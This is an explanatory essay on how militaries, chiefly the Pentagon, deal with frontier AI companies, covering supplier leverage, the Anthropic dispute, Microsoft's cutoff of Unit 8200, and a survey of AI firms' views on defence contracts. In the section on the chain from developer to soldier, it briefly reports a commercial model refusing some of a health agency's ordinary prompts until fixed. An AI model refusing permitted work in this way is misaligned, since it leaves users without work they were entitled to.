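# Cooperation between militaries and civilian AI companies

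## The companies, the militaries and how they deal with each other

Armed forces use general-purpose AI models that private companies build and sell mainly to civilians. The most capable models come from a small group of "frontier AI companies", including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok). A defence ministry is one of their many customers, but it has secret networks and unusual legal powers over its suppliers. The fullest public record of these dealings comes from the United States, where the customer is the Department of Defense, or the Pentagon. The Trump administration calls it the Department of War, but *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) notes that officially changing the name would take an act of Congress.

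### A civilian technology with military uses

AI is a dual-use technology, meaning the same product can serve civilian and military purposes. A general-purpose model needs unusually little conversion for a dual-use technology. A model that can summarise forty insurance claims in a page can do the same with forty intercepted messages. Older AI systems lacked this flexibility because engineers trained each one for a single job, such as recognising images. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) traces the change to June 2017, when Google published the transformer, a neural-network design that made it practical to train one model on broad data and adapt it afterwards.

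The money behind AI also sets it apart from the technologies that shaped the military balance of the Cold War. Then the American state paid, and it kept control. It owned the laboratories that designed nuclear weapons and treated information about the designs as secret by law. Private firms built the missiles, but to government specifications and with no civilian market to turn to. Satellite navigation began as a Pentagon programme and reached motorists later, on terms that the government set. Frontier AI took the opposite route. Investors and paying customers financed the models, and the Pentagon came to a product that was already on sale. Its own AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), describes its approach as "commercial-first". (The office has since become the Super Intelligence Office, in a rebranding that Vincent covers in *Questions about DOD’s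 frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026).)

Governments have also used and funded AI. In the 1990s the American military used a program called DART to plan the movement of people and supplies. Mishra and colleagues give an estimate of $9.2 billion for worldwide military spending on AI in 2023, double the figure for 2022. But that sum covers all kinds of AI, and they find that private firms lead at every stage of making a frontier model, from chip design to training. A military that wants the best model therefore has to get it from a company that does not depend on military orders.

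### What a military does with a general-purpose model

Much of the work is paperwork. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models for unclassified work. Staff can use its version of ChatGPT for tasks such as filling in travel forms, according to Vincent. A pilot programme announced in October 2026 will use AI to help manage the classification and handling of sensitive information. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026), the memo behind the programme attributes "dysfunction" to outdated procedures.

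The Pentagon discloses little about the rest, so this account relies on officials' remarks and contract terms. In Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, speaks of machines that digest far more intelligence than a human analyst could. He also mentions predicting how a conflict might unfold and what supplies it would require. Planners can also use models to write war games. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China used a model from the company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. As of January 2026, Anthropic's terms for defence customers allowed offensive cyber operations (breaking into or disrupting an opponent's computers), according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*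 (2026).

Targeting support is the use of software to find and rank possible targets in satellite images, drone footage and intercepted communications. Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems were built for this purpose, but general-purpose models now run inside military data systems too. According to Michael in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), users of Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that brings battlefield data together, have worked with Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. How often those models are used for target lists is not public. AI control of drones ranges from helping one person command several aircraft to running swarms that share data and adapt together. Mishra and colleagues also foresee that loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find something to hit, will re-rank their targets as conditions change.

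Language models make mistakes in all these jobs, but targeting and drone control draw objections that travel forms do not, because a clerk can correct a wrong form while a missile strike cannot be undone. Having a person approve each strike may help less than one might expect. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that software which filters the data and prepares the options has already shaped the decision before the commander sees it, and that the faster pace of AI-assisted operations changes how people exercise authority over force. This argument is conceptual and rests on no measured case. It also applies, to a lesser degree, to intelligence summaries and plans, since these feed the same decisions.

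Mishra and colleagues make a serious case on the other side. They suggest that AI could reduce mistaken identifications, and they describe warning systems that can pause an attack when they detect civilians or the markings of a humanitarian site. Their argument is about what good systems could do, so whether it holds for a particular system depends on testing.

Once switched on, a fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action or approval. A drone is fully autonomous if a soldier launches it over a road and it then picks out and strikes a truck by itself, but not if a pilot chooses the truck on a screen. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that today's frontier models are too unreliable for such weapons, and that without proper oversight the weapons cannot match the judgment of professional troops. ASIS International, an association of security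 professionals, reproduces his statement.

Intelligence analysis is also contentious when a government uses it on its own residents. Domestic mass surveillance means collecting or analyzing residents' data in bulk, without individual suspicion. An example is buying the location records of every phone in a city and using a model to identify who attended a demonstration, but the term does not cover tapping one suspect's phone under a warrant.

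### The chain from developer to soldier

Soldiers who use these models rarely deal with the companies that made them. They reach the models through the military's own network, a cloud host and often an integrator.

The developer's influence is greatest before delivery, when it can train the model to refuse certain requests or to refuse fewer of them. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Defence and intelligence users get a separate version, Claude Gov. The Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI, according to records that Biddle obtained for *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

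The cloud host runs the data centres where the model operates, and can help decide which developer reaches military networks first. A defence official told Defense One that Claude reached classified networks before other frontier models partly because it was the easiest to deploy on Amazon's cloud, the largest part of the Pentagon's joint cloud programme. Google runs Gemini on its own cloud, while OpenAI has relied mainly on Microsoft's. Before a new Claude model goes into operational use, cloud providers and the Pentagon can each test it with prompts that imitate real work.

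An integrator turns the model into a tool for a particular job. Palantir, the best-known integrator, connects data sources such as commercial satellite imagery and classified intelligence, and shows the results to analysts and commanders. The integrator shapes what data the model receives and can replace one model with another, as Palantir did in 2026 when the Pentagon dropped Claude. To replace a model, operators have to reconfigure the data feeds and test whether the new model behaves as the military expects.

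The military owns the network and decides who may log in and what material a model may handle. GenAI.mil's models are cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's top grade for sensitive but unclassified data. Secret material is kept on other systems. Scientific American reports that Claude was deployed on those systems in late 2024 through a Palantir platform and was, by public accounts, the first large language model used there.

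The soldier or official using the model sees prompts and answers and cannot alter the model. Often they can't connect it to much other software either. One official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) or to use the model in an email inbox. The official said they could do as much in twenty minutes with Claude on a home computer as in four hours on government systems.

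How much a developer can see after delivering a model depends on the set-up. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on facts the government did not dispute. Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor and responds to feedback, but it cannot read the prompts, change the deployed model or shut it down. The model does not change by itself, and improving it requires training a new model to replace it. Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the scoring system cannot block anything.

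*Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI's own account of its deal, describes a very different arrangement. OpenAI's models stay in the cloud, behind safety software that the company runs and updates, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the customer. This would give the company a chance to notice and stop a forbidden use. OpenAI also says that a cloud-only model cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon needs a model on the device. That argument holds for a drone out of radio contact, but it is less convincing for a drone that keeps its link, or for a target list that a data centre compiles and sends out.

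### Policies and contracts

A developer that cannot observe or block a use of its model has to rely on written promises. A usage policy is a company's published rules on what customers may do with its models. A use restriction is a term in such a policy, or in a contract, that forbids a named use, such as writing scam emails. Anthropic restricted the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans in this way, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California calls the policy "a purely contractual limit". The firms whose platforms carried Claude had agreed to that policy, so the restriction could apply to the military even when it used Claude through one of those firms.

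The type of contract partly determines how freely the two sides can negotiate such terms. An other transaction agreement is an American defence contract outside the standard procurement rules, whose terms can be negotiated much as in a commercial deal. For example, if the army wants a start-up to build a trial translation app in six months, the two can negotiate who owns the code and what the army may do with it under such an agreement.

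The current relationship between the Pentagon and AI companies dates from April 2017, when the Pentagon set up Project Maven, with Google as a partner, to identify targets in battlefield data automatically. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against it. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI won Pentagon awards worth up to $200 million each. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the military use a model for anything the law allows. Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and on February 27 Hegseth announced a supply-chain risk designation, a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, which bars it from some or all defence work. OpenAI reached its own agreement the same day. A federal court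 in California ruled against the designation in August, but on September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld a designation under a different statute, and on October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In October senators of both parties proposed new reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026). By December 2 the Pentagon had set deadlines for a planned Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The terms on which companies will work on defence are still unsettled, as is whether shared safety commitments could supply those terms.

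## Where AI companies' power over militaries comes from

Anthropic was in a strong enough position to refuse the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, and the Pentagon later said it had come to depend on a single company's model. Several writers see a general pattern in such disputes. They argue that technology firms that work across borders may become power-brokers in security, outsiders that can change what an army is able to do by giving or withholding support. How well AI companies fit that description depends mostly on how hard they are to replace.

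### The power-broker claim

De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs (2017) made an early, weaker version of the claim that AI companies are power-brokers in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense*, a report for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch research institute. They thought defence organisations were unlikely to compete with companies such as Amazon, Baidu and Google for people, equipment and data. They also described Alphabet, Google's parent company, as one of the most powerful non-state actors in security, and added in a footnote that the big firms had so far been reluctant to let governments co-opt them.

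De Spiegeleire and colleagues gave the example of a project by Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Alphabet. Jigsaw placed advertisements beside search results for terms that people drawn to the Islamic State (ISIS) tend to use, and these led to videos rebutting the group's propaganda. A pilot of about two months brought more than 300,000 people to the videos. De Spiegeleire and colleagues suggested that this arguably did more against radicalisation than armed forces had managed. However, the figures count clicks and viewing time, so they can't show that anyone changed their mind. The example also involves a company pursuing a security goal by itself, which is different from having power over a military.

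The rest of the report contains little about bargaining. Its chapter on the "defence and security ecosystem" advises ministries to imitate platform companies such as Airbnb, which earn money by coordinating the work of outsiders. Its list of wild cards that could speed up or slow down AI includes the physical limits of computer chips and public distrust, but not the withdrawal of a supplier. OpenAI appears only as a non-profit research initiative. De Spiegeleire and colleagues did foresee dependence, and they doubted that companies with commercial motives would protect the public interest without oversight. They offered a set of shared AI principles as a starting point for that oversight.

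*What Does Artificial Intelligence Really Mean for Global Politics?* is a collection of three short essays by Lonergan, Weymouth and Godek. In it, the political economist Stephen Weymouth argues that a small number of firms control the advanced chips, computing infrastructure and frontier models that governments need but do not own. He writes that a handful of AI companies "shape the boundaries of sovereign military power". He also expects governments to retaliate with emergency powers meant for other purposes, and he interprets the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as an example of this.

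*Deterrence in the New AI Age*, a paper by Dev for the Indian defence think tank CENJOWS, borrows two terms from international relations. "Technopolar" describes a world order in which technology companies hold power alongside states. "Corporate autonomy" is a company's ability to use its infrastructure to limit what a state's forces can do. But Dev thinks states still have authority over these firms. His example is ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Since 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, has stopped ASML from selling those machines to China.

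These writers have chips, satellites, cloud storage and AI models in mind, and power over one does not necessarily bring power over another. For AI models, five sources of power matter: the small number of suppliers, their civilian revenue, their control of hosting and updates, their staff and their foreign customers.

### Few suppliers

In September 2026 the Pentagon's Emil Michael told reporters that it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", and that this would have been true even without the dispute with Anthropic. If the military had relied only on Google's Gemini and Gemini had fallen behind its rivals, he said, troops would have been stuck with the weaker tool.

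Few companies build frontier models because the models are expensive to train and need scarce equipment. According to figures that Dev quotes, companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while universities produced 15. Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture. A defence ministry that falls out with its supplier can't build a substitute in a year, even with plenty of money.

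A military can, however, go to the supplier's competitors. Four companies won Pentagon awards in July 2025, so a refusal by one left three others. A small group of suppliers has great power over a buyer only if its members act together, or if one of them sells something that the others cannot match. Frontier AI companies compete hard, and none has stayed ahead for long. Michael exaggerated when he said that the leader changes every month, "maybe every week", but the lead does change often, which weakens any single company's bargaining position.

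The simplest way for a military to reduce an AI company's leverage is to install models from a second and third company before a dispute begins. This costs money because each model needs its own security approval, testing and connections to military data. But a company has much less power to threaten the military when it knows its rivals' models are already on the network.

### Civilian revenue

Anthropic's July 2025 contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, an average of at most $100 million a year. *Fortune* reported in November 2026, citing the company's securities filing, that Anthropic took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Annualised, those figures are $5.6 billion and $68 billion.

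| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the quarter | $1.4 billion | $17 billion |
| Annualised revenue | $5.6 billion | $68 billion |
| $100 million as a share of it | about 1.8% | about 0.15% |
| Time needed to earn $100 million | almost a week | about 13 hours |

Anthropic's military contract was a minor part of its business even in 2025. A year later, the company could lose the contract and make up the money by the end of the next day. A company of this size can refuse a military customer without closing a laboratory or laying anyone off. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, finds that the data company Palantir and the drone maker Anduril have led the growth in Pentagon contracts for AI. These two firms, by contrast, depend on defence orders, so a serious break with the Pentagon would threaten the core of their business.

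The comparison has limits. The contract's ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend, so the actual payments may have been smaller, and revenue is not profit. More importantly, Anthropic stood to lose more than the contract, because a supply-chain risk designation can drive away civilian customers that also work for the Pentagon. The table therefore shows that giving up the contract costs little, but it doesn't measure the cost of being punished for doing so.

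A government could also make its business harder to give up by buying more. The American defence budget for the 2026 fiscal year is about $1 trillion, so $100 million is 0.01% of it and Anthropic's entire annualised revenue is about 7%. If the Pentagon spent several billion dollars a year with one AI company, that company's managers and investors would hesitate more before refusing it. But the Pentagon would also depend more on the company, which works against the remedy of having many suppliers.

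### Control of hosting and updates

A company that runs a service on its own equipment can switch the service off. Two cases show how this can affect a military, although neither involves a frontier AI company and only the second involves AI.

In September 2022, Ukrainian troops retaking occupied territory used Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, to communicate, fly drones and aim artillery. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, reportedly told an employee to cut off the service. Dev, relying on a July 2025 Reuters investigation, describes a sudden blackout in which soldiers panicked, surveillance drones went dark and long-range artillery struggled to hit its targets. SpaceX has called the Reuters report inaccurate. If the report is correct, one executive made the decision, and Dev mentions no contract term or published rule behind it. The cutoff would have done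 so much harm because the troops had no warning and were in the middle of an operation.

The Microsoft case is better documented, since the company has confirmed parts of it. Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency. From 2022 it reportedly stored intercepted phone calls between Palestinians on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, because it thought its own infrastructure was too small to hold an entire population's calls. According to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which reprints a Guardian report, the collection grew to as much as 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data centre. Intelligence officers could play the calls back and analyse them.

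The Guardian and two partner publications revealed the system on August 6, 2025. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to carry it out. On September 25 the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that Microsoft had disabled certain subscriptions of the Israeli defence ministry, including cloud storage and AI services. It did so under a use restriction in its standard terms of service, which forbids the mass surveillance of civilians. The company had also come under pressure from its employees and investors. The cut-off was narrow, and Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue.

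The effect seems to have been small. Unit 8200 apparently moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's questions. Israeli news outlets quoted military officials as saying that the unit had backed everything up and that military operations had not been harmed. The officials had an obvious reason to say so, but the timing supports their account, since the unit had seven weeks to prepare between the first article and the cut-off.

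Microsoft was slow partly because it did not know what its customer was doing. It had reviewed its Israeli business earlier in 2025 and found no breach of its commitments. In the second review it again did not open the customer's files, citing its privacy promises, and instead searched its own accounts, documents and emails. Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting, which drew on sources with information that Microsoft could not access. A host that is able to cut off a customer can therefore still need press reports to know when to do so. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* presents the outcome of the inquiry, which ended in June 2026. *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that the factual findings had not changed and that the company would tighten its controls on work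 with national security agencies.

Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, treats the affair as a new form of a role that legal scholars already recognized, the "surveillance intermediary". Companies such as Apple have long played this role, standing between a government and the data it wants, where they can make access harder. Microsoft went further by withdrawing infrastructure it had supplied for the surveillance. Berger thinks such a check can be useful when courts defer to the security services, but he expects it to weaken if companies use it often, because the agencies will stop relying on private firms, starting with foreign ones.

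Anthropic could not switch Claude off and could only decline to supply the next version. This pressure is slow but real while models improve quickly, because a model that is not updated falls behind its rivals within months. OpenAI's cloud-only arrangement in theory gives it far more control over a military user than Anthropic had.

A military can protect itself by running the model on its own machines, keeping copies of its data elsewhere, and writing a notice period into the contract. Dev recommends that Indian front-line units use small, specialised models that run on the device, so that a lost connection does not disable them. Such models can work on older types of chip, for which India does not depend entirely on TSMC, but they are much less capable than a frontier model.

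### Scarce staff

Few people know how to build and adapt frontier models, and most of them work for companies. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, lists access to talent, data and computing power among the things that will decide which militaries are competitive. Militaries still need specialists after a system is delivered. Lonergan, Weymouth and Godek point out that AI tools in the field are continually adjusted as new sensor data arrive. A supplier can therefore weaken a system by withdrawing its engineers, even if it leaves the software unchanged.

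Expertise also gives companies a say in the rules. The Brennan Center finds that industry leaders now play a larger part in American policy on how the military buys, tests and oversees AI, including products in which they have a financial stake. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has sharply cut its own capacity to test major weapons systems. The Brennan Center also questions whether the Pentagon gets the data it needs to check AI products, since many are proprietary. This influence usually pushes towards faster adoption. Companies can therefore have considerable power over a military without refusing it anything, and a public quarrel like Anthropic's may be a less typical way to use that power.

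A military can reduce this dependence by training its own people. In July 2026, for example, a Pentagon task force taught sailors at Pearl Harbor to build AI agents. A military can also use an integrator such as Palantir, whose engineers can connect a different model to the same system. But it then depends on the integrator, which may be harder to replace than the model.

When a military needs a company's engineers and clears them for secret work, it also gains some power over the company. Those engineers may know things about the military's work that they are not allowed to tell their own managers. In June 2026, Microsoft announced measures that include closer oversight of employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments.

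### Customers in many countries

A company that sells in a hundred countries can more easily refuse a military, because it can survive losing one government as a customer. It may also have commercial reasons to avoid close ties with any military, since each customer wants to know that the supplier will not misuse its data. Smith made this point to Microsoft's employees when he spoke of the "business value" of privacy and of customers' trust.

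This source of power is much stronger abroad than at home. Microsoft could disable an Israeli unit's subscriptions without fear that Israel would regulate its headquarters. Anthropic, by contrast, was in a dispute with the US government, which has authority over its staff, its offices and much of its business because they are in the United States. Similarly, ASML has a monopoly and customers around the world, but it could not sell its best machines to China once its home government refused permission.

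For most countries, an AI company's power is hard to separate from that of the state behind it. Sarah Godek, writing in the collection by Lonergan and colleagues, argues that the United States and China dominate the algorithms, data and computing power that everyone else's military AI will depend on. If relations with either worsened, a smaller country could lose access. The US or Chinese government might make that decision, with the company only carrying it out.

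A country can depend less on foreign AI companies by building its own models and data centres. France plans to develop its own capabilities, but Godek observes that France is the seventh richest country in the world and that most others can't afford to do the same. Even the United Arab Emirates and South Korea have relied on American companies in trying to build national AI. Dev suggests that India combine parts from several foreign partners with processors it designs itself, which would be cheaper and would prevent any single supplier from shutting down the whole system.

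### How hard Claude was to replace

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is the best available test of these arguments, because Anthropic refused a large customer and both had much to lose. The Pentagon clearly had little trouble finding willing suppliers. OpenAI reached an agreement with it on February 27, 2026, the day of the designation, and seven other companies had signed agreements by the end of May. A later section examines the terms.

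Moving the work took longer. Michael said on September 10 that about 90% of classified work had left Claude and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. The work on Palantir's systems, including Maven Smart System, had moved "months ago". The Pentagon took about six and a half months to move nine-tenths of the classified work, overrunning the six-month phase-out that President Trump and Hegseth had announced in February. Defense One had correctly forecast that replacement would take months.

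The cost of the move is harder to establish, and Michael gave no figure in the remarks that Vincent reports. The main cost was presumably the time engineers spent reconnecting and retesting systems instead of doing other work. Quality may also have suffered, though Michael denies it. He said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. He was speaking for one side of a lawsuit, and he offered no measurements. Still, a large loss of capability would have been hard to hide from users, and in any case the Pentagon did not reverse the move.

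During those months the military kept using the product it had declared a risk. According to Lonergan, Claude reportedly helped produce thousands of targeting recommendations in the American and Israeli war in Iran despite the dispute. This is strong evidence of dependence in the short run. The migration could also go so smoothly because Anthropic could not switch Claude off, so the Pentagon chose the pace and always had a working model while it prepared the next one. The episode shows how long it takes to replace a supplier whose product keeps running. A sudden cut-off in the middle of a war, like the one Starlink's users reportedly experienced, would be a much harder test, and this has not yet happened with a frontier model.

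Open-weight models could make it easier for a military to replace an AI company's model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and change it. The developer can't take it back or watch how people use it. If a military can run a good open-weight model, a company that withholds its own model denies the military only what that model does better. That advantage may still matter a great deal in cyber operations or intelligence analysis, but much less for travel forms. Godek notes that China's release of open models gives other countries access to strong algorithms, provided they have the computing power to run them. The Pentagon would have reservations about using a Chinese model in a targeting system, so this option is more useful to some militaries than to others.

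Military-tuned models are commercial models that a developer has adapted for defence users. Several came into use on GenAI.mil in the summer of 2026. They give a military some independence, because a tuned model running on military computers keeps working after a dispute with the developer, as Claude did. But the tuning has to be redone for each new model, usually with the developer's help, and the more a military invests in one company's version, the more it loses by leaving, which gives the developer leverage. A military's best protection is to own the data and tests used in the tuning, because it can take them to another supplier.

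This evidence suggests that an AI company can delay a military considerably. The world's richest military needed more than half a year to move its classified work, even with competitors willing to take it on. A company's power to withhold its service is strongest when it hosts the service and gives no warning. The Microsoft case suggests that this power fades quickly once the customer expects that it might lose access and has a copy of its data.

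An AI company's power to set terms for a military depends on timing. Anthropic's usage policy bound the Pentagon's contractors while the Pentagon had no ready alternative, which was an achievement for a company with a contract worth less than 2% of its revenue. Anthropic lost that power when competitors accepted terms that it would not. Companies would have a lasting say over military uses only if several leading ones insisted on the same limits, or if one were so far ahead that the military would accept its conditions rather than use the second-best model.

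No company has shown that it can veto a military's use of AI. Anthropic kept its future models away from uses it objected to, but the Pentagon could still look for the same service elsewhere, as Unit 8200 apparently did within days. "Power-broker" is a fair description of a company whose terms a military has to take seriously for a few months, but it is too strong if it means that the company can decide what the military will do.

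## What AI firms want from a military customer

A company can keep its technology from a military without a public dispute by not bidding for the work. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) asked executives at 111 American AI firms what they thought of the Pentagon as a customer, and interviewed 15 of them. Bowne, a US Air Force lawyer, found that most liked the Pentagon as a customer but disliked how it buys. He concluded that contract procedure deters firms more than ethical objections do. This seems right for the average firm he studied, but it is a poor guide to the few companies that build frontier models.

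### Who answered

Nobody publishes a list of AI firms that could be useful to the military, so Bowne made one from business databases such as Crunchbase and LinkedIn. He looked for firms whose products had a plausible military use, such as image recognition or robotics, and left out those that worked only in fields like advertising. He invited 370 firms by email or LinkedIn message to take a survey. Of these, 153 agreed and 111 completed it. Most respondents were top executives, vice presidents or directors of sales, and all certified that they knew how their firm made business decisions.

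About 84% of the firms would count as small businesses under a Pentagon contract, and only 11 were public companies. About 77% had carried out at least one Pentagon contract, and a quarter earned 70% or more of their revenue from the Pentagon. Bowne chose his 15 interviewees from 58 volunteers so that their firms varied in size, location and military experience. Three of the 15 firms did no business with the Pentagon.

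Bowne had already published the survey results in February 2021, in *Making the Pentagon an Even More Attractive Customer for AI Upstarts*, so the answers predate ChatGPT by more than a year and a half.

### A good customer with a bad process

In the survey, 79% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that the Pentagon was an attractive customer. Only 4.5% even somewhat agreed that its contracting process was simple and straightforward. When "somewhat" answers are included, 70% agreed that they preferred commercial contracting to Pentagon contracting, and 8% disagreed.

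Revenue was the only attraction that all 15 interviewees mentioned. A Pentagon contract also helps win other customers. An executive at a large software firm said such a contract was worth more than a retailer's contract of the same size, because civilian buyers take the military's approval as a sign of security. Interviewees liked the difficult problems and the sense of purpose among military staff. Many also trusted the Pentagon more than their commercial customers not to steal their ideas.

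Bowne asked what influenced firms' decisions not to work with the Pentagon and which conditions would rule out a contract. Respondents could choose several answers to each question.

| Obstacle | Influences the decision not to work with the Pentagon | Would rule out a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 68% (lengthy process) | 54% (over six months from proposal to funding) |
| Data rights | 35% (intellectual property concerns) | 55% (unlimited government rights) |
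| Security clearances | 41% | 36% |
| Cost | 23% (too costly) | 20% (special accounting standards) |
| Ethics | 8% (ethical concerns) | 9% (possible use on a weapon system) |

Delays hurt start-ups most. A firm with enough cash for nine months can't wait a year for its first payment, and one executive said that start-ups go out of business waiting. Large firms survive the wait but may deliver an outdated product. A director at one of them said that by the time a recent contract came through, the company no longer wanted to supply the hardware it had promised. Losing bidders can also delay the work further by challenging the award, a process that has no equivalent in commercial sales.

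Much of the cost of working for a military comes from rules that apply only to government work. Firms hire specialist lawyers and accountants, and some set up a separate federal business to keep their government and commercial accounts apart. They also pay for the security approval that software needs before it can run on a military network. A firm may also need staff with security clearances and a secure building before it can begin work.

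Firms also want to talk to the people who will use the product. Some 94% said that contact with end users during a contract was very or extremely important. A developer needs to see the data and learn where the model goes wrong, which is hard to do through a purchasing office. Bowne's *Industry Perspectives on Contracting With the Defense Department* (2022), an article about the interviews, quotes an executive who could sit down for hours with a team of 60 data scientists at the bank J.P. Morgan. Such access was rare at the Pentagon. Another executive wanted to check in with military users every week or two but could get only monthly meetings.

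### Who owns a model that has learned from military data

Intellectual property came up in the interviews more than any other subject. The standard procurement rules assign rights in software largely according to who paid to develop it. With "unlimited rights", the government may use, change and disclose the software for any purpose, and may let others do so. With "government purpose rights", it may do the same internally, but outsiders may use the software only for government work.

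These rules fit machine learning badly. Suppose a firm has paid to develop a model that finds cracks in pipelines, and the air force pays the firm to retrain it on air force photographs of aircraft wings. The two sides can easily disagree about who paid for the result. If the government obtains government purpose rights, it could give the retrained model to a competitor that wins the next maintenance contract. A firm whose main asset is its model might lose more that way than the contract pays.

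Standard contracts can also require a firm to seek patents on inventions it makes during the work. Many AI firms would rather keep such inventions secret, since a patent makes them public.

The Pentagon has good reasons to want some of these rights. It may need the code to fix a security flaw or connect the model to an older system, and it does not want to depend on one supplier for ever. Interviewees generally accepted this if officials explained what they needed and paid for it. Some praised escrow, which gives the government access to the code only if, for example, the supplier goes out of business.

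### What firms said about ethics

About 65% of firms agreed or strongly agreed that they trusted the Pentagon to use AI ethically. About 65% were also comfortable with the Pentagon using their product for lethal purposes, but this figure includes those who only "somewhat" agreed. Counted the same way, trust comes to 76%, so firms were warier of lethal use than the matching figures suggest. A quarter were neutral about lethal use and 11% were uncomfortable with it. (Bowne's 2021 article puts the comfortable share at 75%, which does not match the full results in his thesis.)

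In the survey, 22% of Silicon Valley firms were uncomfortable with lethal use, compared with about 6% of the rest. Bowne reports that seven of the twelve uncomfortable firms came from Silicon Valley. These numbers are small, but most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in or near Silicon Valley.

None of the interviewees called ethics an absolute deal-breaker. Several distinguished general technology from products made for combat. One executive compared this to selling the military cars but not tanks. His company would supply image-recognition tools, and what the military then ran on a drone was up to the military. This distinction is hard to maintain for frontier models because they need little conversion for military work. Most interviewees would accept lethal use with a human in control, but a few people from start-ups would not.

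Others treated ethics as a business risk because they feared that civilian customers would avoid a company linked to killing. But in the survey, 24% chose "ethical reasons" as a motive for working with the Pentagon, three times the share that chose ethical concerns as a reason not to.

Some respondents gave more weight to staff objections in their written comments. One firm lost 12 job candidates after telling them about a small Pentagon research award, and found it harder to raise money from investors. It closed in December 2019, although the respondent did not attribute this to the award. Another respondent called employees' reluctance the firm's "#1 issue" in defence work, and quoted a typical complaint about a president who boasted of his nuclear button on Twitter. Even managers at such firms who have no objection themselves may be unable to staff a project. A survey of executives can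 miss much of this, which is one reason to compare it with surveys of engineers.

### The optimal buyer theory

Bowne explains his findings with social exchange theory, which holds that people and firms enter a relationship when they expect more from it than from the alternatives. An AI firm with plenty of civilian customers will compare the Pentagon with them. Bowne's "optimal buyer theory" sets out the comparison as a decision tree with six questions:

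1. Will the buyer and the firm work on the problem together, or will the firm just fill an order?
2. Are the terms flexible and open to negotiation?
3. Can the firm talk freely with end users?
4. Is the competition quick, with demonstrations instead of long written proposals?
5. Do the terms resemble those of a commercial contract?
6. Is the work challenging, interesting or important?

A contract is most attractive to firms when the answers to all six questions are favourable. The Pentagon has an advantage on the last question, since few civilian customers can offer such problems, but it does badly on the other five when it uses standard procurement.

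A second tree applies this to American contract law. Its first branch is the choice between standard procurement and an other transaction agreement, whose terms are negotiable. Suppose the navy wants to predict when ships' pumps will fail. Under standard procurement, officials typically write a detailed specification and post it on a government website that firms new to defence seldom read. They then compare written proposals, restrict contact with bidders while they decide, and add dozens of mandatory clauses. Under an other transaction agreement, they can describe the problem, advertise it on social media and give several firms sample data. They can drop the weaker entries early, negotiate data rights with the best firm, and let it revise the model as sailors try it out.

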